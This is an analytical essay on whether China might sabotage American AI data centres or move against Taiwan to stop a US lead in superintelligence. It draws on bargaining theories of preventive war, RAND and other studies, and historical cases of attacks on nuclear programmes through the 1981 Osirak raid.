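# Would China attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI data centres if the United States were about to win the race to superintelligence?

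## The question and its background

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some researchers expect this work to lead, perhaps within a few years, to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Others think it is decades away, or that present methods will never produce it.

Many in the first group also argue that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate every other. It might use the AI to design new weapons, break into its rivals' computers and multiply its industrial output, until no rival, even one with nuclear weapons, could resist it. Strategists call a lead of that size a decisive strategic advantage. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describes what the losing side would have to fear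 in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025). The paper, which uses "ASI" for artificial superintelligence, counts China as almost wholly disempowered if the Communist Party falls from power or the country ceases to be a great power.

Suppose Chinese leaders came to believe this, and also that the United States was about to build superintelligence and China could not catch up. They would then have a reason to act first. China claims Taiwan, whose factories supply the American AI industry, and could try to seize it. China also has skilled hackers, agents abroad and missiles that can reach North America, so it could try to wreck an American data centre. Either attack might start a war between two nuclear powers. But on this view, waiting would mean leaving China's future to a rival that could not commit in advance to using its power with restraint.

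### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, though writers differ on exactly how capable it must be. They also define superintelligence differently. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), defines it as a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Delaney requires only that it exceed people in every strategically important field. The looser definition is enough for this question, since an AI that could out-hack and out-plan a rival's armed forces would alarm that rival whatever its other weaknesses.

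Compute means the chips, and the electricity to run them, that developers use to train and operate AI. Training is the long calculation in which a model learns from data. Once a model is trained, a developer with more chips can run more copies of it at once. If those copies can do AI research, each generation of AI could speed up work on the next, a process that researchers call an intelligence explosion, and a small lead could grow into a large one. The size of the lead therefore matters more than reaching any fixed end point. Delaney points out that an American superintelligence would not threaten China much if Chinese systems stayed nearly as good.

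Destroying a data centre immediately removes compute that its owner is using. Cutting off a chip factory deprives data centres of new chips but leaves the installed ones running, so the damage takes longer to appear.

Scholars of war distinguish preventive attacks from preemptive ones. A state attacks preventively when it expects to be in a weaker position later, and preemptively when it thinks the other side is about to attack. A Chinese strike to stop the United States from building superintelligence would be preventive, unless Beijing believed that Washington was about to turn its AI against China. Writers on AI, including Delaney, often use "preemptive" for both.

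### Why Taiwan and a few large sites matter so much

Nvidia, the American company whose chips most leading AI developers use, designs its chips but relies on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC does most of its advanced production in Taiwan. Nobody could replace its plants there quickly, because an advanced chip plant costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build. It also needs lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply, and engineers with long experience of running those machines.

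The leading AI companies have put much of their compute into a small number of very large campuses. Training a large model means splitting one calculation among many thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, which works best over short, fast connections. A site also needs as much electricity as a city, and few places can provide it. Delaney describes American compute as very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. He notes that building data centres underground or spreading training over many sites would make it less vulnerable, though both would take time and money.

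### How far behind China is

The longest consistent measurement of the gap between American and Chinese models comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many test results into a single index of model capability. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The data end in December 2025.

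During 2026 several other measures suggested that the American lead had almost disappeared. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) described the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. Business Today (2026) gave the report's figure for March, when the best model from Anthropic, an American developer, led by 2.7%. In early October The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) carried a similar estimate from Bloomberg Intelligence, based on scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. The Chinese company DeepSeek had reached 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, a gap of about 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. However, only three of the top 15 models on the same test were Chinese.

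Percentages like these are a poor guide to who is winning. When two models both score above 80 on a test, the better one can't be far ahead, and a ranking can change within weeks. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in July on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A gap in months is more useful here because it shows how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now reached.

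The newest figures of that kind come from late November 2026 and point to a widening gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM 5.3, a leading Chinese model, is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also cites a September estimate from Mozilla that put open-weight models three to six months behind the frontier. Anyone can download these models, and they include many of the Chinese ones. The article suggests that the Chinese lag could now grow to nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, although a recent change of method accounts for some of that difference. Six to seven months is probably the best single estimate of the gap at the end of 2026.

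Epoch AI gives a shorter figure, an average of four months since January 2026, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones, whatever their country. All these figures also leave out models that companies have not released. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, expects companies to release few new models during an intelligence explosion, because they would rather spend their resources on the next advance. If he is right, public tests would understate the American lead during the period when it mattered most.

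The compute gap is larger, and firm numbers are harder to find. American supporters of export controls, the rules that bar China from buying the best chips, estimate from published data and product plans that Nvidia's leading chips in mid-2026 were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main supplier. They think the ratio could reach 17 in 2027. These figures compare individual chips, not how many each country owns. For total compute, *AI 2027* gives China about 12% of the world's AI-relevant supply in early 2026 and 10% by August 2027, against 70% for all American companies, though these are assumptions in a story, not measurements. Spending also favours the United States. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that Zhipu AI, the maker of the GLM models, has raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into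 OpenAI.

Chinese companies have kept close to their American rivals partly by relying on American technology, and Washington is trying to stop this. They have rented advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The Korea Times reported that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies also accused them of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Several of the leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on it. By November, the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules on renting out chips, and Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. Zhipu had reportedly postponed releases because it lacked chips, according to Tom's Hardware. A Chinese leader could conclude from all this that the United States is trying to stop China from catching up.

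Whether a lag of half a year is dangerous depends on how fast AI improves. At the pace of recent years it means a somewhat weaker product, but it could matter much more in an intelligence explosion. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China is only two months behind by August 2027, but the gap keeps growing because AI speeds up American research 25-fold and Chinese research tenfold.

### Who has asked the question

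Alexander writes that if the United States were on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, and everybody could see it coming, China might have to choose between giving up and doing "something dramatic", such as striking American data centres. He compares China's position to learning that an enemy will have nuclear weapons next year. He also thinks the same fear could instead push both countries towards a deal, and perhaps a joint international project.

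In *AI 2027*, the scenario he helped to write, Chinese officials weigh such choices twice. In 2026, Communist Party members worried about the Western advantage in chips discuss a blockade or full invasion of Taiwan. China instead steals an American model in February 2027. The United States responds with cyberattacks on the leading Chinese AI company, and both sides move forces around Taiwan. By August the Chinese debate has grown more urgent. Doves want to try another theft, perhaps by getting agents inside a data centre, and hawks want action against Taiwan. Chinese diplomats also sound out Washington about an arms control treaty, without success. In the same month, the White House asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres in case the American lead comes under threat. China never invades Taiwan in the story, and *AI 2027* says little about why.

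The debate among strategists began with *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argue that great powers will sabotage any rival that makes a solo bid for superintelligence, a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Critics of the idea include researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation with long experience of nuclear strategy, and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report on the Chinese side of the question.

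Delaney weighed the arguments on both sides and estimated probabilities. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to be disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect that, he puts the chance that it would act and set American AI back by at least six months at about 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 42% chance, which includes cyberattacks, and he thinks those are far likelier than missile strikes. These numbers are one analyst's judgement. He also says that the same reasoning would apply to the United States if China were ahead, and that Russia might have more reason to attack than China because it has no other way to compete.

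Forecasters have mostly treated AI and Taiwan separately. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that predictions about AI tend to ignore the chance of a war over the island, even though progress in AI could change whether and when China invades, and an invasion for other reasons could change the course of AI. Transformer objects to the race framing itself, arguing that American companies have oversold it and that the Chinese government cares more about spreading useful AI through the economy than about reaching AGI first. If China does not think it is in such a race, it has no reason to start a war over losing it.

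### The options, from mildest to gravest

Delaney lists the things that China might do to American AI in order of severity. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. Cyberattack: hackers disrupt training runs and data centres.
2. Unattributed sabotage: China secretly hires, for instance, American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, damage grid connections or blow up a data centre.
3. Attacks on people: assassins kill leading AI researchers, one after another.
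4. Conventional missiles: China openly strikes data centres and the electricity grid.
5. Nuclear use: China hits AI sites with small nuclear weapons, or sets off warheads high above the United States so that the electromagnetic pulse ruins electronics across much of the continent.

He expects the actions at the top of the list to be much more likely than those at the bottom. He also expects China to start near the top, which would leave time to negotiate before any of the worst actions.

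Taiwan is not on the list, and it does not fit neatly on any one rung. A blockade could begin with ships and inspections, without any shooting. An invasion would be a larger operation than a missile strike on a few buildings, but it need not touch American soil. China also has reasons to want the island that long predate AI. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, notes that President Xi Jinping has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027. However, The Week's *What would happen if China invaded Taiwan?* (2026) reported that American intelligence agencies judged in 2026 that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027.

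China could also do both. Delaney observes that attacks on AI sites in the United States would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan than they do in peacetime.

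## Why a state that is falling behind might attack

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that broadly agree on how a war would end should be able to settle on something like that outcome without fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) treats their failure to do so as the central puzzle about war.

Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100. Country A would win a war 60% of the time, the winner would take everything, and fighting would do 10 worth of damage to each side. War is then worth 50 to A (60 minus 10) and 30 to B (40 minus 10). Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 is at least as good as war for both.

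Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach such a deal. One is that they hide things from each other. Before the war of 1904, many Russians underrated the Japanese army. Japan had no good way to correct them, because Russia would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the war plan might have spoiled it. The other reason is that, even when both sides know everything relevant, one of them may stand to gain later by breaking the deal. If no higher authority can stop it, the other side has little reason to accept the deal today. This is the commitment problem, and Fearon argues that it causes preventive war.

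A state that is growing stronger would rather avoid a war while it is still weak, so it has good reason to promise its rival favourable terms. But once it is strong, it can and will demand better terms for itself. The rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight while its odds are better. This can happen even if neither side misjudges the other or wants a war. Fearon also stresses that the declining state can attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Similarly, an American superintelligence could alarm Beijing by allowing Washington to dictate terms on Taiwan, on trade or on the Communist Party's hold on power, even if it were never used in a war.

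Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that the Russian army would soon be too strong for them. Even without attacking anyone, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Germany could not have relied on a Russian promise to hold back, because Russia would have been tempted to break it whatever its intentions. But Fearon doesn't think this fear caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and the fear mostly made them more willing to risk war. Similarly, fear of American superintelligence might matter most by making Beijing bolder in a crisis that had started over something else.

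### How large the shift in power must be

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when the declining state would rather fight than wait. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, his condition becomes:

Δ × (1 − d) > d

Here Δ is how much the rising state's chance of winning a war will increase, and d is the share of the disputed value that a war would destroy. Both lie between 0 and 1.

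In this example, the United States is the rising state and China the declining one, which means only that China expects its position against the United States to get worse. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of what they are disputing (d = 0.2), and superintelligence would raise the American chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.8 (Δ = 0.4). China attacks, because the American gain in the chance of winning times the share that survives a war, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, is more than the 0.2 a war would destroy. If China fights now, it has a 0.6 chance of winning the surviving 80%, which is worth 0.48. If it waits, the United States can insist on what it could expect from a war, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and China gets the remaining 0.36.

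If the American chance rose only to 0.6, the United States could insist on 0.48 and China would keep 0.52, slightly more than it could expect from fighting. With these costs, China would do better by attacking only if the American chance were about to rise by more than 0.25. The starting chance of 0.4 does not affect this threshold, so the argument depends on how much further ahead the United States is about to move and not on the lead it already has.

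Powell's general condition also takes account of time:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

B is the total value, now and in every later period, of what the two states are dividing. M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what the rising and the declining state can each secure by fighting in the current period, t, and M₁(t+1) is what the rising state could secure by fighting one period later. The discount factor, δ, is the value in the current period of a benefit worth 1 in the next. The left side of the condition measures how fast the rising state's power is growing, and the right side measures what the two states save by not fighting.

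If the benefits are worth 1 in each period and δ is 0.9, then B is 10. With the same odds as before, M₁(t) is 3.2, M₂(t) is 4.8 and M₁(t+1) is 6.4. The left side is 2.56 and the right side is 2, so China attacks. If δ is 0.7, the left side is 0.43 and the right side is 0.67, so China does better by waiting. A low δ can represent a long delay before the balance of power changes. During that delay, the United States could keep the peace by letting China have everything in dispute, and if the delay is long enough, this makes up for the worse terms China gets afterwards. An intelligence explosion lasting a few months would leave little time for such concessions.

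Under the simpler formula, the condition can never hold if war would destroy half or more of the value in dispute, because Δ cannot be larger than 1. A large nuclear war would almost certainly destroy that much, so in Powell's model China would not start an all-out war to stop an American superintelligence, however decisive it expected the American advantage to be. Fearon's version is less reassuring because it treats the damage from war as a one-time loss, which looks small to a patient state compared with an endless stream of benefits. Powell's assumption seems better for nuclear war, whose damage would last.

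Fearon thinks the rising state can avoid war by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, so that its rival has less to fear. European powers sometimes did this in the nineteenth century by letting others match their territorial gains. The United States could in principle share chips or AI models with China, but these are themselves sources of power, and Washington would have to worry about how a stronger China would use them. Finland faced this difficulty in 1939, when Stalin demanded some tiny islands that he thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

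### When delay is enough

In these models, a war is fought until one side wins, and the winner gets everything. But China could gain from an attack on American AI without winning a war, just by slowing the United States down. A few extra months might let Chinese laboratories catch up or steal the leading model, or give diplomats time to reach a deal.

A simpler test fits this situation better. China gains from an attack if:

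(q₀ − q₁) × L > C

q₀ is the chance of an intolerable defeat if China does nothing, and q₁ is the chance if it attacks. L is the harm from that defeat. C is the expected harm from the attack itself, including the risk that it escalates into a larger war. L and C must be in the same units, so the examples below set L at 100 and measure C relative to it. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose China has a 0.30 chance of an intolerable defeat, which would do it 100 units of harm. Secret sabotage would lower that chance to 0.20, a gain of 0.10 × 100 = 10. The expected loss from sabotage is 4, so it is worthwhile. An open missile strike would do more damage and lower the chance of defeat to 0.10, a gain of 20. But its expected loss is 50, made up of 10 from losses that are sure to follow, such as sanctions, and 40 from a one-in-ten chance of a war that would do 400 units of harm. The strike is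 therefore not worthwhile, even though it lowers the chance of defeat by twice as much as sabotage.

The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Attack | q₀ | q₁ | L | Gain | C | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 0.30 | 0.20 | 100 | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Sabotage with a shorter delay | 0.30 | 0.27 | 100 | 3 | 4 | No |
| Open strike | 0.30 | 0.10 | 100 | 20 | 50 | No |
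| Open strike, worse defeat | 0.30 | 0.10 | 300 | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| Open strike, 2% chance of war | 0.30 | 0.10 | 100 | 20 | 18 | Yes |

The length of the delay has to be weighed against how far Chinese models are behind, which is roughly six or seven months. If an attack stopped American progress for six months while Chinese work went on as usual, China would nearly draw level. A delay of one month would leave most of the gap in place, as would a longer one if the United States responded by wrecking Chinese data centres. An attack might also convince Washington that it had to disarm China as soon as it could. In that case the attack could bring the defeat closer, making q₁ higher than q₀.

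A greater L makes every attack more attractive, but leaders who fear a terrible defeat still have reason to prefer sabotage to an open strike, as long as sabotage works. With these numbers, an open strike has a positive net gain only when L is above 250. At an L of 300, its net gain is 10, compared with 26 for sabotage, and the strike becomes the better choice only when L is above 460. The danger of an open strike is greatest if sabotage has failed, or if leaders think it will.

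Fear of defeat alone is not enough to make an attack worthwhile either. A leader who puts the chance of defeat at 0.95, and thinks an attack would lower it only to 0.93, gains just 2 from attacking when L is 100. But an open strike can become worthwhile without any change in what China fears if its leaders come to think the United States would probably not retaliate, as in the last row of the table, where only that belief changes.

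The test also compares only attacking now with never attacking, but China could wait for better information. Delaney thinks that if AI improves over months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. Waiting makes sense as long as an attack would still work later, which stops being true when the Americans are about to harden their data centres or their AI is about to become good enough to defend them.

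### What leaders would have to believe

The most direct application of this theory to AI is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025). They draw on Fearon and later work on preventive war to ask when the race for AGI might lead a state to use force. RAND published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes its main findings in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI*.

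Burdette and Demelash use four variables, most of which correspond to a term in the test above. The first is the expected shift in the balance of power. A large, fast and lasting shift makes defeat more likely and more harmful. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind can expect to catch up and, as Clark notes, has less reason to attack.

Burdette and Demelash then ask how well each preventive strategy would work, which is the difference between q₀ and q₁. This depends heavily on how concentrated the computing power is, so they recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. Their third variable is the cost of each strategy, which corresponds to C.

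The last variable is how inevitable a conflict seems. If Chinese leaders expect a war with the United States sooner or later, they have less reason to avoid one now, because they would expect to suffer some of the losses anyway. Burdette and Demelash also count excessive demands by a stronger rival as conflict, which reflects Fearon's point that a declining state may fear the peace it would have to accept later.

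Of all these factors, beliefs about the shift in power raise the odds most. Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater still if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. These beliefs would give a Chinese leader the same motive to attack whether or not they were true.

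Even so, Burdette and Demelash rate the probability of war as low in absolute terms. It helps explain why that, in their account, leaders might risk war if they believed four things at once: that AGI would shift power decisively and permanently, that this would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force could prevent it, and that they could use force without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway. The last two are hard to believe together, because an attack big enough to stop a country with many data centres is also the kind most likely to start a general war.

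They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A country that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may be able to use it in the attack, while a country trying to stop a rival from getting it has to act on a forecast. If the finding is right, the United States might be more likely than China to attack once it had AGI and China was close behind. In *AI 2027*, the American plans to strike Chinese data centres follow this logic.

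War could be unlikely even if sabotage is much more likely. Delaney's 42% includes cyberattacks, and the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict could also happen without war. The two groups disagree more about how much damage China could do without starting a war than about whether it would start one.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race towards artificial general intelligence") suggests that not knowing what AGI will be like might strengthen the pressure on leaders to act. This uncertainty might also discourage them from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

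Clark concludes that explaining to political leaders how powerful AI may become, though normally a good thing, could also make them more willing to attack. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that armies adapt to new threats, and that AGI would face many of the same obstacles that make decisive victories rare in wars between great powers. Leaders who accept this have less reason to strike first. The argument is persuasive about battlefields, but it doesn't remove the fear that a country could gain enormous bargaining power without winning a battle, through explosive economic growth or the ability to break into a rival's computers.

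*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a July 2025 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reaches a similar conclusion. It considers six routes to war, whereas Burdette and Demelash concentrate on preventive attack.

### A game between two governments

Burdette and Demelash ask what one state would do. Philip Root, also a RAND researcher, models the choices of both the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (June 2026). In the basic game, the two countries choose once between cooperating and sabotaging each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other chooses, but both would be better off if they cooperated.

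Suppose China and the United States each get a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage. If only one of them sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. The United States does better by sabotaging whether China cooperates (4 instead of 3) or sabotages (2 instead of 1). The same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 2. Root finds the same pattern in his model. Mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

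He then makes the game more realistic by adding "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because it often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating in the next round. An example in Fearon's article suggests why it might not help here. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of later punishment can't prevent a betrayal that kills the victim. Similarly, a state that expects a rival's superintelligence to leave it permanently powerless can't count on being able to punish the rival afterwards.

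Powell shows that an advantage to striking first can undermine peace in the same way as a rising rival does. A state that holds back lets the other side attack first, which lowers its own chance of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of the value in dispute and both states are patient, no peaceful deal will hold when a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it attacks first than if it is attacked. Fearon doubts that leaders often think like this. Even the leaders of 1914, who had extreme views about the value of striking first, had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks the advantage of striking first mostly narrows the range of deals that both sides could accept, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

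Root's final version adds risks that both countries share, including misuse of AI, its spread to others, and AI that does not do what its makers intend. As these risks build up, they could create conditions for cooperation, because winning the race is worth less if the winner might lose control of its AI.

The model has only two players, so it leaves out Taiwan, Russia and the companies that own most of the American data centres. It also treats each government as a single decision-maker, which can mislead. Powell explains that a ruling group may reject a settlement that would be better for the country and choose war if winning would help it stay in power. The temptation is stronger when the group keeps more of the country's wealth for itself. Chinese leaders who expected American superintelligence to end Communist Party rule might therefore accept risks that made no sense for China as a whole.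 They would also have to consider that a failed attack could bring the Party down sooner.

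## What leaders did when a rival was close to the bomb

Several governments have had to decide whether to attack a rival that was trying to build nuclear weapons. Their choices are the closest evidence on what Chinese leaders might do, because no government has yet faced the same decision about a rival's AI programme.

### How often states have attacked

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps collected the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They counted attacks meant to delay a rival's bomb, including wartime raids. A later version of the list, which runs to 2007, has 16 attacks.

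Most attacks on nuclear programmes came during wars that had started for other reasons. The Allies repeatedly attacked a plant in German-occupied Norway that made heavy water for the German programme. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) found only two attacks in peacetime, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Other governments planned attacks but dropped them. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* mentions Egyptian plans against Israel in 1967, Indian plans against Pakistan in the 1980s and American plans against North Korea in 1994.

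A state was more likely to attack a rival, or consider it, if the two had a history of violent conflict, if the rival's government was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests diverged. Other researchers reran the data in 2020 and got the same result as Fuhrmann and Kreps for violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases.

Fear of retaliation and international condemnation made no measurable difference. This seems to conflict with some of the individual histories. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute, and Fuhrmann writes that India held back partly because it expected international condemnation. He also thinks the military consequences helped dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea. With so few cases, a statistical test can easily miss such influences.

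China and the United States fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and their interests diverge widely, so two of the three warning signs are present. The third is missing because the United States is a democracy, and every state that suffered such an attack before it had nuclear weapons was a non-democracy. But autocracies seem to attract attacks because others expect them to use their weapons recklessly. Chinese leaders may doubt that American elections give them much protection against this, so American democracy may reassure them less than it would British leaders.

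### Why secrecy matters

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a government's decision to invest in new weapons. In their model, if rivals can see that decision perfectly, their threat to attack before the weapons are finished deters the investment, and there is peace. If they can't, the government is tempted to build in secret and reveal the weapons only once they are finished. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without proof that it is building them.

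If a rival's secret weapons programme would do a state 100 units of harm, and an attack certain to prevent this would do it 20, attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the programme exists is above 20%. A state that attacks at 25% will be wrong about the programme three times out of four. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 was a mistake of this kind, since Iraq no longer had the weapons programmes that Washington feared.

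If attacking would do a country only 5% as much harm as its rival's breakthrough, a 5% suspicion that the breakthrough was coming would be enough to justify the attack. Sabotage would do China much less harm than war, so Chinese leaders would need much less evidence of an American breakthrough to order it.

### The Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1949

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build one, but in July 1948 the CIA thought that mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most likely. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

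Some Americans wanted to use force to stop rivals from getting the bomb. In early 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the nuclear plants of any country that was not a firm ally. President Truman's government instead proposed international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected.

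An American attack on the Soviet Union would have been unlikely to succeed. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, and it did not know where all the Soviet plants were. The Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Many officials also thought Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Calls for such an attack continued into the 1950s, and the government rejected them.

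The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, although Burdette and Demelash expect states to be more willing to attack when they are defending a monopoly.

Stalin's position in 1945 was closer to the one Beijing might face. The United States had just demonstrated a weapon that he did not have and could not defend against. He did not attack. He ordered a crash programme to build his own bomb, sped it up with information from spies inside the American project, and kept a large army in Europe that could threaten America's allies in the meantime. He could wait because he expected to catch up, and because the few bombs the Americans had at first were not enough to defeat him. Chinese leaders who thought they could never catch up would have less reason to wait.

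### The Chinese bomb, 1963 and 1964

China was the next target Washington considered. President Kennedy feared that a nuclear China would be more aggressive, and his national security adviser told the CIA in January 1963 that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear programme were foremost in the president's mind. Burr and Richelson, in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, describe a huge effort to find out what China was doing.

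According to the National Security Archive (2001), a research group that publishes declassified documents, Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing and covert paramilitary operations, and talked to senior Taiwanese officials about attacking the Chinese nuclear sites. Fuhrmann notes that the options included small nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind.

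A State Department study of October 1963 argued that a Chinese bomb was less dangerous than it looked. According to the National Security Archive, the study described the bomb's military value to China as a deterrent against attack on its own territory. It predicted that the United States would remain much stronger even if China built intercontinental missiles, and that China would continue its existing behaviour, such as probing its borders and supporting revolutionaries. The study concluded that existing policy needed no change. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) reports that Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably.

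In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities, but left open the possibility of attacking them if war broke out for another reason. China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected the test to come later and the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. An attack based on their information might have missed the plant that enriched the uranium.

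The Diplomat's title overstates the study's influence, since the Soviet refusal also mattered and Johnson was campaigning for election as the candidate of restraint. But the study shows how a government can talk itself out of a preventive attack. It made the expected shift in power look small. Chinese officials could write a similar paper about American AI, arguing that nuclear weapons would still protect China. That argument would be much less convincing if they expected superintelligence to make those weapons useless.

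### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Only one of the five cases involved a nuclear-armed target and a serious plan to attack it. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and dozens of men died in the fighting that followed. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and had a few dozen warheads, but few ways to deliver them to Soviet cities.

Soviet engineers had helped design China's nuclear plants before the two countries fell out, so Moscow knew the targets unusually well. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed the plants. Fuhrmann counts this as a case in which a government seriously considered attacking, but the Soviet leaders may also have been trying to frighten China.

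The Americans made it clear they disapproved of an attack. An attack could also have led to a long war against a much more populous country, with some risk that a Chinese bomb would get through. China put its forces on alert and moved its leaders out of the capital, but it also agreed to talks on the border, which was probably what Moscow most wanted. The crisis suggests that a small and vulnerable arsenal provides some protection, though how much is unclear. It also shows that a threat can win concessions without an attack, so warnings from Beijing about American data centres would not necessarily mean that it had decided to strike.

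### Osirak, 1981

In the late 1970s France was building a research reactor for Iraq at Osirak, near Baghdad. The reactor was officially civilian and open to international inspectors. Israel's leaders believed that Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin spoke of another Holocaust.

Israel first tried covert methods. Its agents are thought to have blown up parts for Iraq's reactor in a French port in 1979. In 1980, according to Georgia Tech, they allegedly bombed an Italian engineer's home and his company to frighten Europeans who were helping Iraq. Work on the reactor continued, and by 1981 it was close to starting up. Bombing it after it started up could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. On 7 June Israeli aircraft destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was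 already at war with Iran and could do little to retaliate.

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the raid had set Iraq back by as much as 15 years. Sceptics doubt that it gained any time. They argue that Iraq could not easily have made plutonium in a French-built reactor with French technicians and inspectors present, so the raid removed a route to the bomb that might never have worked. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that the raid did have one useful side effect, because France refused to help the Iraqi programme afterwards.

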